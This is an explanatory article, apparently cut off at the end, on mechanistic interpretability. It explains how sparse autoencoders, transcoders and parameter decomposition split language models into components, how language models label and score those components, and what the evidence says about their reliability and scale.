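# Using labelled components of a neural network for ablation, classification and editing

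## What does it mean to split a model into labelled components?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much recent work in the field is on decomposition, which means splitting the inside of a network into thousands of small parts, or components, and labelling each one. A label is a short description, written by a person or a language model, of what a component responds to or causes. For example, one component of a small language model is labelled as active on coordinating conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but". Researchers hope to use labelled components in several ways: to remove one and see what stops working, build a classifier from a few of them, trace how one influences another, and change the model by changing one component.

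A trained model doesn't come with an inventory of labelled components, so someone has to find them after training. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design only the training process and need not understand the mechanisms it produces.

### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps, grouped into layers. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. They are mostly arranged in matrices. Its activations are the numbers that the layers compute from each input, so they differ between inputs. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes for one position in the input.

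Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and swaps each token for a vector, its embedding. Each layer then computes something from the vector at that position and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After k layers it is

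x = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₖ

where e is the embedding and each o is the output of one layer. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the total into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token is as the model's next word. Since the unembedding is linear, each layer's direct contribution to a logit is also one term in a sum, if one sets aside a rescaling step that transformers apply along the way.

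A typical layer has two halves. The attention half consists of several heads, which run in parallel and move information between positions. For example, at the end of "the princess lost", a head can bring forward information from the position of "princess". The other half, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes a language model that is tiny by present standards, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its residual stream still has 768 numbers per position, and each layer has six heads and 3,072 neurons.

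### Why neurons and heads make poor components

Neurons are the natural components to label first because the architecture already separates them, but labelling them mostly fails in language models because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pictures of both cats and cars. An accurate label for it would be "cats or cars", and removing it to make the model forget cats would also damage the model's handling of cars.

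It also takes more neurons than components to account for a model's behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, that make a verb agree with its subject. Fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, whereas it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat favours the components, because some of them were catch-all terms for whatever the decomposition had failed to capture, and the authors acknowledge that such a term isn't fairly comparable to a single neuron. But crowdworkers who rated both neurons and components found the components significantly easier to interpret.

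The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of its input) than its activations have dimensions. It does this by giving each feature a direction that is almost perpendicular to the others. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

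In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced the effect by training very small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but began to represent more, at overlapping angles, when the features were rare. The researchers say it is very unclear what generalises to real networks.

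*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is one hypothesis about its cause. Bereska and Gavves list other possible causes. The features might be perpendicular to one another but not line up with the neurons, or noise during training might spread one feature over several neurons. If misalignment between features and neurons were the only cause, a network would have no more features than dimensions, and older statistical techniques such as principal component analysis, which can never return more directions than there are dimensions, might still find them. Under superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so these techniques cannot find them all, even in principle. Current methods therefore look for far more components than there are dimensions (64 times as many, in the case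 of Marks and colleagues).

A related problem with attention heads is that one computation can be spread over many of them. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a sparse replacement for an attention layer, in which each component could draw on any mixture of the layer's heads, and then a second version that tied each component to a single head. To reach the same accuracy, the tied version usually needed two to four times as many active components, and it paired more unrelated tokens. They describe this result as preliminary. Braun and colleagues reached a similar view by splitting the attention weight matrices into pieces, most of which have some weight in every head. As they note, this is only suggestive, since a piece can have weight in a head without doing anything useful there. They also traced particular behaviours, such as attending to the previous token,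 and found that these were distributed across heads too.

### Decomposing, labelling, testing

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of reverse engineering a network into three steps, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

Decomposing a model means finding a better set of parts than neurons and heads. One approach splits the activations, typically with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Another, used by Braun and colleagues, splits the weights into a sum of very simple matrices. In both approaches, an optimisation procedure finds the parts without anyone specifying which concepts to look for. The parts seldom add up exactly to the original, and the difference is called the reconstruction error. In the autoencoders of Marks and colleagues, this error was between 1 and 15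 per cent of the variance in the activations.

At this stage a component is only an index number and some vectors. To label it, a person or a language model reads the passages on which it is most active, or looks at which output tokens become more or less likely without it, and writes a one-line description of what it does. The two kinds of evidence can lead to different labels, because the inputs that activate a component need not resemble the outputs it affects.

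To test a label, researchers treat it as a hypothesis. If a component represents female pronouns, they should be able to predict which new sentences will activate it and roughly how removing it will change the output. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have often skipped this step and presented hypotheses as conclusions.

Splitting a model into components and labelling them can go wrong independently. The decomposition may isolate a real part of the model that then gets the wrong label, such as "nursing" for a component that tracks female pronouns. Or a label may describe perfectly when a component is active, even though the model's output hardly depends on that component. So you can't tell from a failed test alone whether to rewrite the label or discard the decomposition.

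### Probes, ablation, steering and editing

One example illustrates the remaining terms. Marks and colleagues took a collection of short professional biographies and kept only those of male professors and female nurses. On these they trained a linear classifier, on top of Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses. Gender predicts the answer perfectly in this data, so nothing in training discourages the classifier from relying on it. The classifier did rely on gender. On a balanced set, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, its answers matched the person's gender 87 per cent of the time and their profession only 62 per cent. Researchers have since used this set-up to test other methods, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to three language models.

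A classifier of this kind is a probe: a simple model, usually linear, that predicts a concept from another model's activations. To train one, a researcher collects texts and marks each with the right answer (0 for professor, 1 for nurse), runs the language model on them and records the activation x at some layer. An optimiser then fits a vector w and a number b so that

p = σ(w · x + b)

comes as close as possible to the marks, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself does not change. The researcher then checks the probe on texts that it has not seen, preferably ones that differ from the training texts in some relevant way. The result is cheap, with one weight for each dimension of the activation, and w picks out a direction that goes with the concept.

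Sharkey and colleagues name two main weaknesses of probes. Training a probe requires carefully chosen examples of a well-defined concept, so researchers can find only concepts they already thought to look for. Probes also detect only correlation. A successful gender probe shows that the activations contain information about gender, but not that the model uses it. The biographies pose a further problem, because a training set of only male professors and female nurses gives a profession probe and a gender probe identical labels. More data of the same kind would not separate the two concepts.

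Ablation speaks to the question of use. It means removing a component while the model runs, by setting it to zero or to its average value, and comparing the output with the normal one. If m is the score for "nurse", the effect of a component on a biography is

m(with the component removed) − m(as normal).

Suppose a component is active on female-associated language. If setting it to zero sharply lowers the nurse score for a woman's biography, the classifier was using gender to score that biography. Patching is similar, but instead of setting the component to zero, it substitutes the component's value from a different input, such as a man's biography.

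To steer a model, the researcher instead adds a vector to the activations during the run, or holds a component at a chosen value, to see how the behaviour changes. For example, adding a "female" direction while the model processes a male professor's biography might change the predicted profession to "nurse". The effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. Editing, in the strict sense, changes the weights, so it affects every later input. The literature uses the word loosely, though. Marks and colleagues, for example, call it editing when they ablate components from a classifier.

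### What the components are supposed to add

Researchers can do some version of all this without decomposing the model, by fitting probes, erasing directions, patching whole layers or retraining. The case for labelled components therefore depends on how they compare with these methods. Sharkey and colleagues call for fair comparisons with the relevant alternatives, on real tasks that nobody picked for convenience. At the start of 2025 they judged that interpretability tools had not proved consistently useful in such comparisons, so the four promised advantages are best read as claims to test.

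For ablation, labelled components are meant to let people identify what to remove by reading the labels. Someone who already suspects a gender bias can gather biographies with gender labels, find the gender direction with a probe and erase it. Components are meant to help someone who doesn't suspect the bias or has no balanced data. That person can read through the components the classifier depends on and remove those irrelevant to its task, as Marks and colleagues did with 55 of 67. They could not do the same with neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them. The method works only to the extent that the labels are right, and only if the reconstruction error does not also contain the gender signal.

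Labelled components could make a classifier readable. An ordinary probe is a list of several hundred weights on unlabelled dimensions. A classifier built on labelled components would be a short sum with terms such as "hospital vocabulary" and "female pronouns", and a reviewer could object to the second term before anyone deployed the classifier. Whether a readable classifier would be less accurate is an empirical question.

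Tracing the connections between components should show the path information takes through a model. A probe can locate gender information at a layer, and ablation can establish that it matters, but neither shows how the information got there or where it goes next. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account of work by Braun and colleagues at the company, gives the example of why the small model continues "the princess lost" with "her" and not "his". One route seems to carry a signal of femaleness forward from "princess" through attention. Another responds to the verb "lost" and raises the scores of object pronouns, including "her". This account is based on a diagram called an attribution graph, which covers a single sentence and which Goodfire describes as a rough approximation of how strongly the parts interact.

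Editing a component may allow a local change to the model. The standard alternative is fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour, which can change many weights at once in ways that nobody can interpret. Braun and colleagues found one piece of a weight matrix that responds to the eyes of emoticons and rewrote it by hand, after which the model completed every emoticon with the "o" of a shocked face. Goodfire reports side effects about as small as those of fine-tuning but acknowledges that a performance gap remains.

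## How do the main methods find the components?

All four uses start from a decomposition. The third main family of methods, besides sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition, is transcoders, which split what a layer does to its input. All three leave a remainder that the parts don't cover, so nobody can label, ablate or edit what is in it.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard equations. The encoder turns an activation x, a vector of n numbers, into a much longer vector of M numbers:

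f(x) = s(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder turns the longer vector back into an approximation of the activation:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b. The function s sets most of the M numbers to zero and allows none to be negative. Each of the M entries is a latent, and each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in the model's activation space. Writing dᵢ for the column of latent i gives

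x = b_dec + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_M(x)d_M + ε

where ε = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. Most of the terms are zero. For the word "princess" in a fairy tale, the sum might come down to 5 times a direction for female people, 4 times a direction for royalty, a few dozen smaller terms and the error. (These numbers are invented.)

To find the dictionary, researchers run the model on a large amount of ordinary text, record the activations at one place in the model and minimise

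‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

on average. The first term is the squared length of the error. The second counts the latents that are not zero, and λ sets how much extra error is worth accepting to save one latent. Without the second term the problem would be trivial. A dictionary with two entries per dimension, one for positive values and one for negative values, could copy every activation exactly and explain nothing.

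The model does not determine λ or M. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with targets of 10 to 150 active latents per position and dictionaries of 16,000 to a million entries, so one layer of one model can have many different decompositions.

The number of active latents is hard to minimise directly because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the count the same, which gives the optimiser no gradient to follow. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' values instead, but this also discourages large values. TopK SAEs keep the K largest latents and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs, the type that McDougall and colleagues mostly use, give each latent its own threshold, leaving values above it unchanged and setting values below it to zero. Both newer designs make it easier to separate whether a latent is active from how active it is.

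A more serious limitation is that the loss measures only distance within the activation, not how the model uses that activation afterwards. An SAE can have a small error and still drop a faint direction that the next word depends on. It can also use up latents on a strong direction that later layers hardly use. To counter this, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their SAEs with an additional loss term, the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions when x̂ replaces x. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they match.

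### Transcoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder with a different target. It takes the input x of an MLP layer and approximates the layer's output y:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec, trained to minimise ‖y − ŷ‖²

again under pressure to keep few latents active. Each latent then amounts to a small rule, by which a certain pattern in the input adds a certain vector to the output. Together, the rules can stand in for the layer. If the attention patterns are held fixed, the direct connection between two latents in different layers is linear. This makes transcoders convenient for tracing how one component influences another.

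There are two common extensions. A skip transcoder adds a matrix that goes straight from input to output:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

W_skip is meant to handle the linear part of what an MLP layer does, which would otherwise take up many latents. But whatever passes through W_skip belongs to no latent, so it gets no label.

A cross-layer transcoder covers all the MLP layers at once. Its latents take their input from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and of every later one, so that for layer l

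ŷˡ = bˡ + (the sum, over every layer k up to l, of Wᵏ→ˡ fᵏ)

where fᵏ holds the latents that take their input at layer k, and Wᵏ→ˡ is the decoder from layer k to layer l. This design addresses a form of superposition in which a model builds up one feature over several layers. Separate transcoders would show such a feature several times over, as a chain of near-duplicates. A cross-layer transcoder can show it once. But it needs a decoder for every pair of layers, so a 12-layer model needs 78 decoders instead of 12. McDougall and colleagues kept the cost down partly by starting from latents of their single-layer models and skipping those too similar to one they had already picked at an earlier layer.

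### Parameter decomposition

SAEs and transcoders are both new networks, trained to imitate something that the original model computes. Braun and colleagues object that the imitation has a different mathematical form from the original, so a transcoder latent doesn't tell anyone which of the model's own weights to change. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. It writes each weight matrix W as

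W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each product uvᵀ is a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind, and is called a subcomponent. Multiplying the equation by an activation x shows what a subcomponent does:

Wx = (v₁·x)u₁ + (v₂·x)u₂ + … + (v_C·x)u_C + Δx

The subcomponent measures how far the input x extends in the direction of v and outputs u multiplied by that amount. The remainder Δ is defined as whatever the sum of the subcomponents leaves out, so the equation holds exactly.

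The number of subcomponents, C, can be larger than the number of rows or columns in the matrix. This allows for computations in superposition, but it also means that there are infinitely many ways to split the same matrix, and the weights alone give no reason to prefer one. The method therefore assumes that each input uses only a small part of the model, and it looks for a split in which each input needs few subcomponents.

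To make "needed" precise, Braun and colleagues give each subcomponent a causal importance g at each position in the text. A value of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent there, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output, and a value of 1 means that one can't. Measuring this directly for every subcomponent on every input would take far too long, so they train a second network to predict it from the model's activations. By its published dimensions, this second network has about 400 million weights in its layers alone, roughly six times as many as the entire model they decomposed with it. The subcomponents are simple, but a large network that nobody has interpreted predicts which ones matter on a given input.

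The condition on the split uses masks. Each subcomponent is multiplied by a number

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is also 1 and the subcomponent stays whole. If g is 0, the mask can take any value, so the subcomponent can stay, disappear or shrink. The remainder Δ always has a causal importance of 0. Braun and colleagues then demand that the masked model give nearly the same output as the original for every choice of r. In other words, any set of subcomponents that includes all the important ones should reproduce the output, whatever else it includes.

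A much easier test would only require the output to stay the same when all the unimportant subcomponents are removed together. But if two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, removing both changes nothing, so the easier test would count both as unimportant. The stricter test counts both as important because removing either one alone would change the output.

Braun and colleagues also describe a useless decomposition that passes the easier test. It has a separate matrix for every text in the training data, which produces the right output on that text and is counted as important only there. The output is correct when all the other matrices are removed, but the decomposition is just a lookup table that one could build without looking inside the model. It fails the stricter test, in which the other matrices may be left in, because their contributions would add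 up and ruin the output.

### The five loss terms of VPD

The version of this method that Braun and colleagues published in May 2026 is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It trains the subcomponents and the importance network together on a weighted sum of five loss terms:

- Stochastic reconstruction is the KL divergence between the original model's output and the masked model's output, with each r drawn at random. It keeps the average combination of ablations harmless.
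- Adversarial reconstruction is the same divergence, but a second optimiser chooses the values of r to make it as large as possible. This looks for harmful combinations that random draws would almost never hit.
- Importance minimality adds up gᵖ over all subcomponents and positions. Without it, the importance network could satisfy both reconstruction terms by predicting 1 everywhere. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer and closer to a plain count of the subcomponents in use.
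- Frequency minimality charges extra for subcomponents that are important often, and so encourages the optimiser to separate unrelated jobs that happen to fit into one rank-one matrix.
- The last term is the average squared entry of Δ. It keeps the remainder small.

The frequency term is the least obvious of the five. Ignoring the exponent p, it gives a subcomponent that is important at N positions a penalty of N × log₂(1 + N). The penalty is about 9,970 for one subcomponent that is important at 1,000 positions, but about 8,970 in total for two that are each important at 500 of them. Importance minimality alone would penalise both cases equally, since each has 1,000 important cases in total. Braun and colleagues added the frequency term after noticing subcomponents that took part in one computation when v·x was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative. They are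 not confident that this or any of the other terms is the best choice.

VPD had two predecessors. Attribution-based parameter decomposition made every component as large as the whole model and used gradients to estimate which ones mattered. Stochastic parameter decomposition introduced rank-one subcomponents, learned causal importance and random masks, to which VPD adds the adversarial masks and the frequency term. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, tested the stochastic method only on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms. It was less reliable on language models. Without the adversarial term, some masks that should have been harmless damaged the output more than random ones did.

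### VPD on a small language model

Braun and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer model they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 main weight matrices (four attention matrices and two MLP matrices in each layer). They left out the embedding and unembedding, which hold a large share of the parameters in such a small model, about 39 million of 67 million.

The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents and used about 10,000. On average, 205 of them had a causal importance above zero at each position in a text, or between eight and nine per matrix. Fully describing one matrix in the usual mathematical sense could take up to 768 rank-one parts. The number of active subcomponents per position varied by layer, with 92 in the last layer and 19 in the second.

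A short list of active parts is useful only if those parts reproduce the model's behaviour. Braun and colleagues measured this with the cross-entropy loss on text not used in training. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The original model's loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7 per cent. The table shows how the loss changes when the decomposition replaces the original weights. Every row after the first also leaves out the remainder Δ.

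| What stays in the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, unmasked | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Every subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
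| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows pretraining compute recovered, which is more informative than the loss alone. It is the share of its total training compute that the original model had used when it reached the decomposed model's loss. A figure of 10 per cent means that the decomposed model predicts text only as well as the original did a tenth of the way through training. The original model's loss fell quickly at first and very slowly towards the end, so a rise of just 0.01 in the loss reduces the compute recovered by almost a fifth.

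The unmasked figure of 82 per cent shows that the subcomponents add up to nearly the original weights, but this is a fairly weak result because it uses all of them at once. Explaining an output in terms of the 205 important subcomponents relies on the row for importance above 0, where the figure is 11.8 per cent. The text these reduced models generate usually still looks similar to the original's. But much of what the model learned late in training must lie in subcomponents that the importance network scores as zero, or in interactions that the explanation leaves out.

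Braun and colleagues deliberately did not train for the masked figures directly, though doing so would have made them much better. They say that almost perfect reconstruction is trivial to reach with importance values as masks, because subcomponents can then be fitted to the outputs without capturing the model's own computation, as in the lookup table. The lower figures are therefore more informative than high ones from a test the decomposition was trained on. The reproduction also breaks down under a long enough adversarial search for bad masks, so the decomposition only partly meets the requirement that every permitted set work.

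The only other reported figure available for comparison is the 10 per cent that GPT-4 recovers when an SAE with 16 million latents replaces the activations of a single layer. Braun and colleagues regard their own 8 to 27 per cent as favourable, since they replaced every layer. But the comparison is weak, because GPT-4 is far larger and has a different training curve, and they note that the measure is comparable only between models that used training compute about equally efficiently.

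Their comparison with transcoders on the same small model is more useful. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and recorded how much the loss rose for a given number of active parts. VPD did better than both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders under three ways of counting the parts, but the test favoured VPD because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's output separately. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, VPD's lead disappeared. VPD still held up better when the test differed from the training objective, whereas the transcoders did well mainly on the objective they were trained on.

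### What each method leaves out

With an SAE, the remainder is the vector ε, which varies by input and can contain anything the dictionary was too small to represent. An SAE also doesn't show which weights produced a latent's direction or which weights use it. Explaining a computation from a list of latents takes further work, which can introduce more errors.

A transcoder describes its own computation rather than the model's. If its output matches the layer's on ordinary text, the transcoder's rules are sufficient to imitate the layer there, but the layer may work by different rules, and the two outputs may differ on unusual text. Standard transcoders also cover only the MLP layers. The attention patterns, which determine what information moves between positions, have to come from the original model or from a separate method.

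Parameter decomposition applies to any weight matrix, including those in attention, and its parts are pieces of the model's own weights. The remainder Δ is the same matrix for every input, so it is easier to inspect than ε. But splitting the matrices doesn't explain what happens between them. Within an MLP layer, the outputs of many subcomponents combine at the same neurons before passing through a nonlinear function, and Braun and colleagues have only preliminary results on how they interact there. A mechanism that needs several matrices also appears as separate subcomponents, which someone has to group. Braun and colleagues wrote a clustering procedure for this but hardly used it, because the single subcomponents were usually easy enough to interpret.

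The differences between the families are partly notational. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that a transcoder can count as a special case of parameter decomposition. In their notation, a subcomponent contributes g(v·x)u to the output, where g is 1 when the subcomponent is active and 0 when it isn't. A transcoder is the case in which the same vector determines both whether a subcomponent is active and how strongly. Their own method uses separate vectors for the two. It trains one encoder whose latents reconstruct the model's activations, as in an SAE, and each latent also switches one rank-one piece of a weight matrix on or off.

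### How large a model can each method handle?

SAEs and transcoders work on models large enough to be useful, and anyone can download them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, the suite that McDougall and colleagues describe. Google DeepMind said it was, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. The suite has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and making it required storing about 110 petabytes of data. It includes versions for both the base and chat models. It has cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and one billion parameters.

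Laboratories may have gone further on their own closed models, as the SAE on GPT-4 suggests. In February 2026, Goodfire wrote about collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters. SAEs are trained on activations, but collecting them doesn't mean that an SAE was trained. Research priorities limit such work as well as cost. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the Google DeepMind team behind the suite has made fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

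Parameter decomposition has been scaled up far less. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey wrote in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that the four-layer model was still the largest with a full decomposition. When Braun and colleagues published that decomposition, they called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". Vigouroux and Sharkey are more cautious, although Sharkey worked on both papers. They describe scaling up as costly and risky because frontier models are several orders of magnitude larger and have no known answers to check the results against.

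To avoid this problem, the researchers decompose only what the model uses on a chosen set of inputs. They train on two streams of text, the target inputs and ordinary text. On the target inputs, a few subcomponents must account for the model's behaviour by themselves, whatever amount of Δ an adversary removes. On ordinary text, Δ stays in place and handles everything that the target inputs don't use. Δ therefore deliberately contains most of the model, whereas in VPD it should contain almost nothing. When the target was the programming language CSS, this procedure found 1,638 subcomponents in the four-layer model, using about 7 per cent of the computation that the full decomposition took. With two short lines of Python code as the target, it found 248 subcomponents in a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. The procedure saves computation, but researchers have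 to know in advance which behaviour to look at.

Cao and colleagues decomposed larger models by relaxing the requirements. In September 2026 they reported decomposing all 72 main weight matrices of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, and single matrices in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which have about two and eight billion parameters. Each piece has to help reproduce the output of its own matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to travel back from the end of the model. They dropped VPD's loss terms for matching the weights and for surviving ablation after finding that these had mixed or harmful effects. Whether GPT-2 small now counts as the largest fully decomposed model therefore depends on whether the pieces must add up to the weights and be removable in any combination.

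VPD itself did badly when run on the same single matrices. In one test, a language model was given four passages on which a component was active and one passage from a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The success rate for VPD's subcomponents was 37 per cent on GPT-2 small, 20 per cent on Gemma-2-2B and 22 per cent on Qwen-3-8B, compared with 57 to 68 per cent for the new method. VPD still did badly on the larger models when subcomponents were counted as active only above a higher threshold of causal importance.

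This is the best evidence so far on whether VPD scales. It is discouraging, but it comes from the developers of a competing method. Braun and colleagues warn that the learning rates and the weight on importance minimality usually need extensive tuning for each new model. They also trained on about 13 billion tokens of text, according to their published settings, whereas Cao and colleagues used two billion. A fair test would need someone experienced with VPD to tune it on a model of that size.

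## How are components labelled, and when is a label reliable?

A decomposition can have 10,000 subcomponents or a million latents, too many for people to label by hand. Language models usually write the labels, and other language models check them. The standard checks measure how well a label describes the inputs on which a component is active. A high score doesn't guarantee that the component will work as a detector or that removing it will have the effect the label suggests.

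### Writing a label and scoring it

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 to label latents. The paper took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, recorded how active a latent was on every token, and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. It then selected the 20 fragments with the highest activations and gave GPT-4 five of them with the numbers attached. GPT-4 was asked to explain when the latent was active, and its explanation became the label.

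To score the label, the researchers gave it to a second model, GPT-3.5, with ten text fragments that GPT-4 had not seen, and asked it to guess the latent's activation on each token. The closer the guesses were to the real values, the better the score. Researchers call this method simulation. Five of the fragments were random, and the other five were ones on which the latent was highly active. Ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, and most latents would never be strongly active in a random sample that small, leaving little to predict. The researchers say they would prefer random text if the sample were large enough.

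In two newer tests, the scorer gives a yes or no answer instead of a number. In detection, the scorer reads the label and judges whether each passage as a whole activates the component. In fuzzing, which *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer uses the label to judge whether they are the ones that activate the component. The two tests catch different mistakes. Suppose a component is active on the word "bank" only in passages about rivers, but its label is just "the word bank". The label would do well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token, but worse on detection because the scorer would also pick passages about financial banks.

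The same work tries a less direct test, surprisal, which measures whether reading the label helps a language model predict the passages on which the component is active. This test agreed least with the others, and the researchers think its set-up needs improvement. Another test is to have a language model write new passages based on the label, then see whether they activate the component.

Such tests often use small samples. *Group-SAE* (2024) picked 64 latents at random from each SAE and showed the labelling model 20 short passages per latent, ten that activated the latent and ten chosen at random. The same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote and scored the labels.

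### How much does a score mean?

The average label score for a whole SAE is at least repeatable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the labelling test from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations, five times on one SAE with different random seeds. The mean score was 0.839. With one run of each, two SAEs can be distinguished only if their scores differ by at least about 0.016. But across four variants of the same SAE design, label scores differed no more than expected from chance variation in training. Chanin also checked several other metrics against synthetic data in which the correct components were known, but could not check labels this way because the synthetic data contains no text to describe.

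A high score doesn't require a trained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models of many sizes and on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, the usual scores were too similar to distinguish the two. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so an SAE can learn a latent for the word "and", and a language model can label it correctly. The label would be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned.

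Regularities in the test data can also let a scorer answer correctly without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about these structural shortcuts. A simple safeguard is to repeat the test with an unrelated component's label. If the score barely falls, the original label contributed little to it.

### Finding the odd one out

A label can score low because it is wrong or because the component has no pattern to describe. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) checks the component separately, without using a label. In its intruder detection test, a language model reads several passages that activate the component and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. It can do this reliably only if the activating passages have something recognisable in common.

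Braun and colleagues used intruder detection to compare VPD's subcomponents with transcoder latents from the same four-layer model. VPD's results depended heavily on the threshold for counting a subcomponent as active, and improved drastically when the researchers ignored causal importance values below 0.1. With that cut-off, the subcomponents did about as well as the latents of transcoders trained in the usual way, one layer at a time, and better than those of transcoders trained on the model's final output.

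The researchers defend the cut-off because the reduced model predicts text almost as well without the weaker values. That seems reasonable, but they don't report a similar cut-off for the transcoders, whose weak activations may be noisy too. So at best, VPD matches ordinary transcoders on this measure. The result also comes from a very small model, and VPD did far worse when Cao and colleagues tested it on larger ones.

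### What a component responds to and what it does

All these tests concern the inputs that activate a component, but someone who plans to remove or edit it cares more about how it affects the output. A component might respond to verbs such as "lost" and promote pronouns such as "her". The labels "verbs that take an object" and "an object pronoun comes next" would both be accurate, but only the second helps predict what will change when the component is removed.

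Part of the effect can be read directly from the weights. If a latent has direction dᵢ and value fᵢ, it adds

fᵢ (u_t · dᵢ)

to the logit of token t, where u_t is the row of the unembedding that belongs to t (again setting aside the rescaling step). Sorting the vocabulary by u_t · dᵢ gives a list of the tokens that the latent promotes most, without running the model on any text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also bases its account on the weights. The formula leaves out whatever the latent does by way of later layers, which for a latent near the start of a large model may be most of its effect. Measuring the whole effect requires an intervention such as ablation, and how well activation predicts the result is a separate question.

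Braun and colleagues based their labels on both kinds of evidence. For each subcomponent, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro up to 30 passages on which the subcomponent's causal importance was above 0.1. They chose these passages at random rather than by strength, and included up to 20 tokens of context on either side. They also gave Gemini tables of the tokens that typically occurred at the active positions and the tokens the model tended to predict there. They asked for an eight-word label and a short explanation.

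Gemini received passages selected by causal importance, so the labels describe the inputs on which a subcomponent matters, not every input it responds to. A subcomponent can react strongly to an input but have its effect suppressed later in the model, and Gemini was instructed to treat such cases as background. The table of predicted tokens shows only what the model predicted while the subcomponent was important, not how much the subcomponent contributed to that prediction, so the labels don't record measured effects.

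The labels also missed subcomponents tied to position. Two subcomponents in the second attention layer tend to be active on the tokens right after the first token of a text, whatever those tokens are. Braun and colleagues note that their automated labelling seems to have missed this. That is probably because Gemini's prompt contained words and activation values but no position numbers, so the only clue would have been an unusually short context on the left. More generally, a labelling model will tend to describe a component by whatever the prompt makes easy to see, which is mostly vocabulary and topic.

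### What the strongest examples hide

Most labelling procedures rely mainly on a latent's strongest activations because these are the clearest. But a latent that activates strongly on "princess" might also activate weakly on any mention of a family. A label based on its strongest activations would be "royal women", which would not fit most of its activations.

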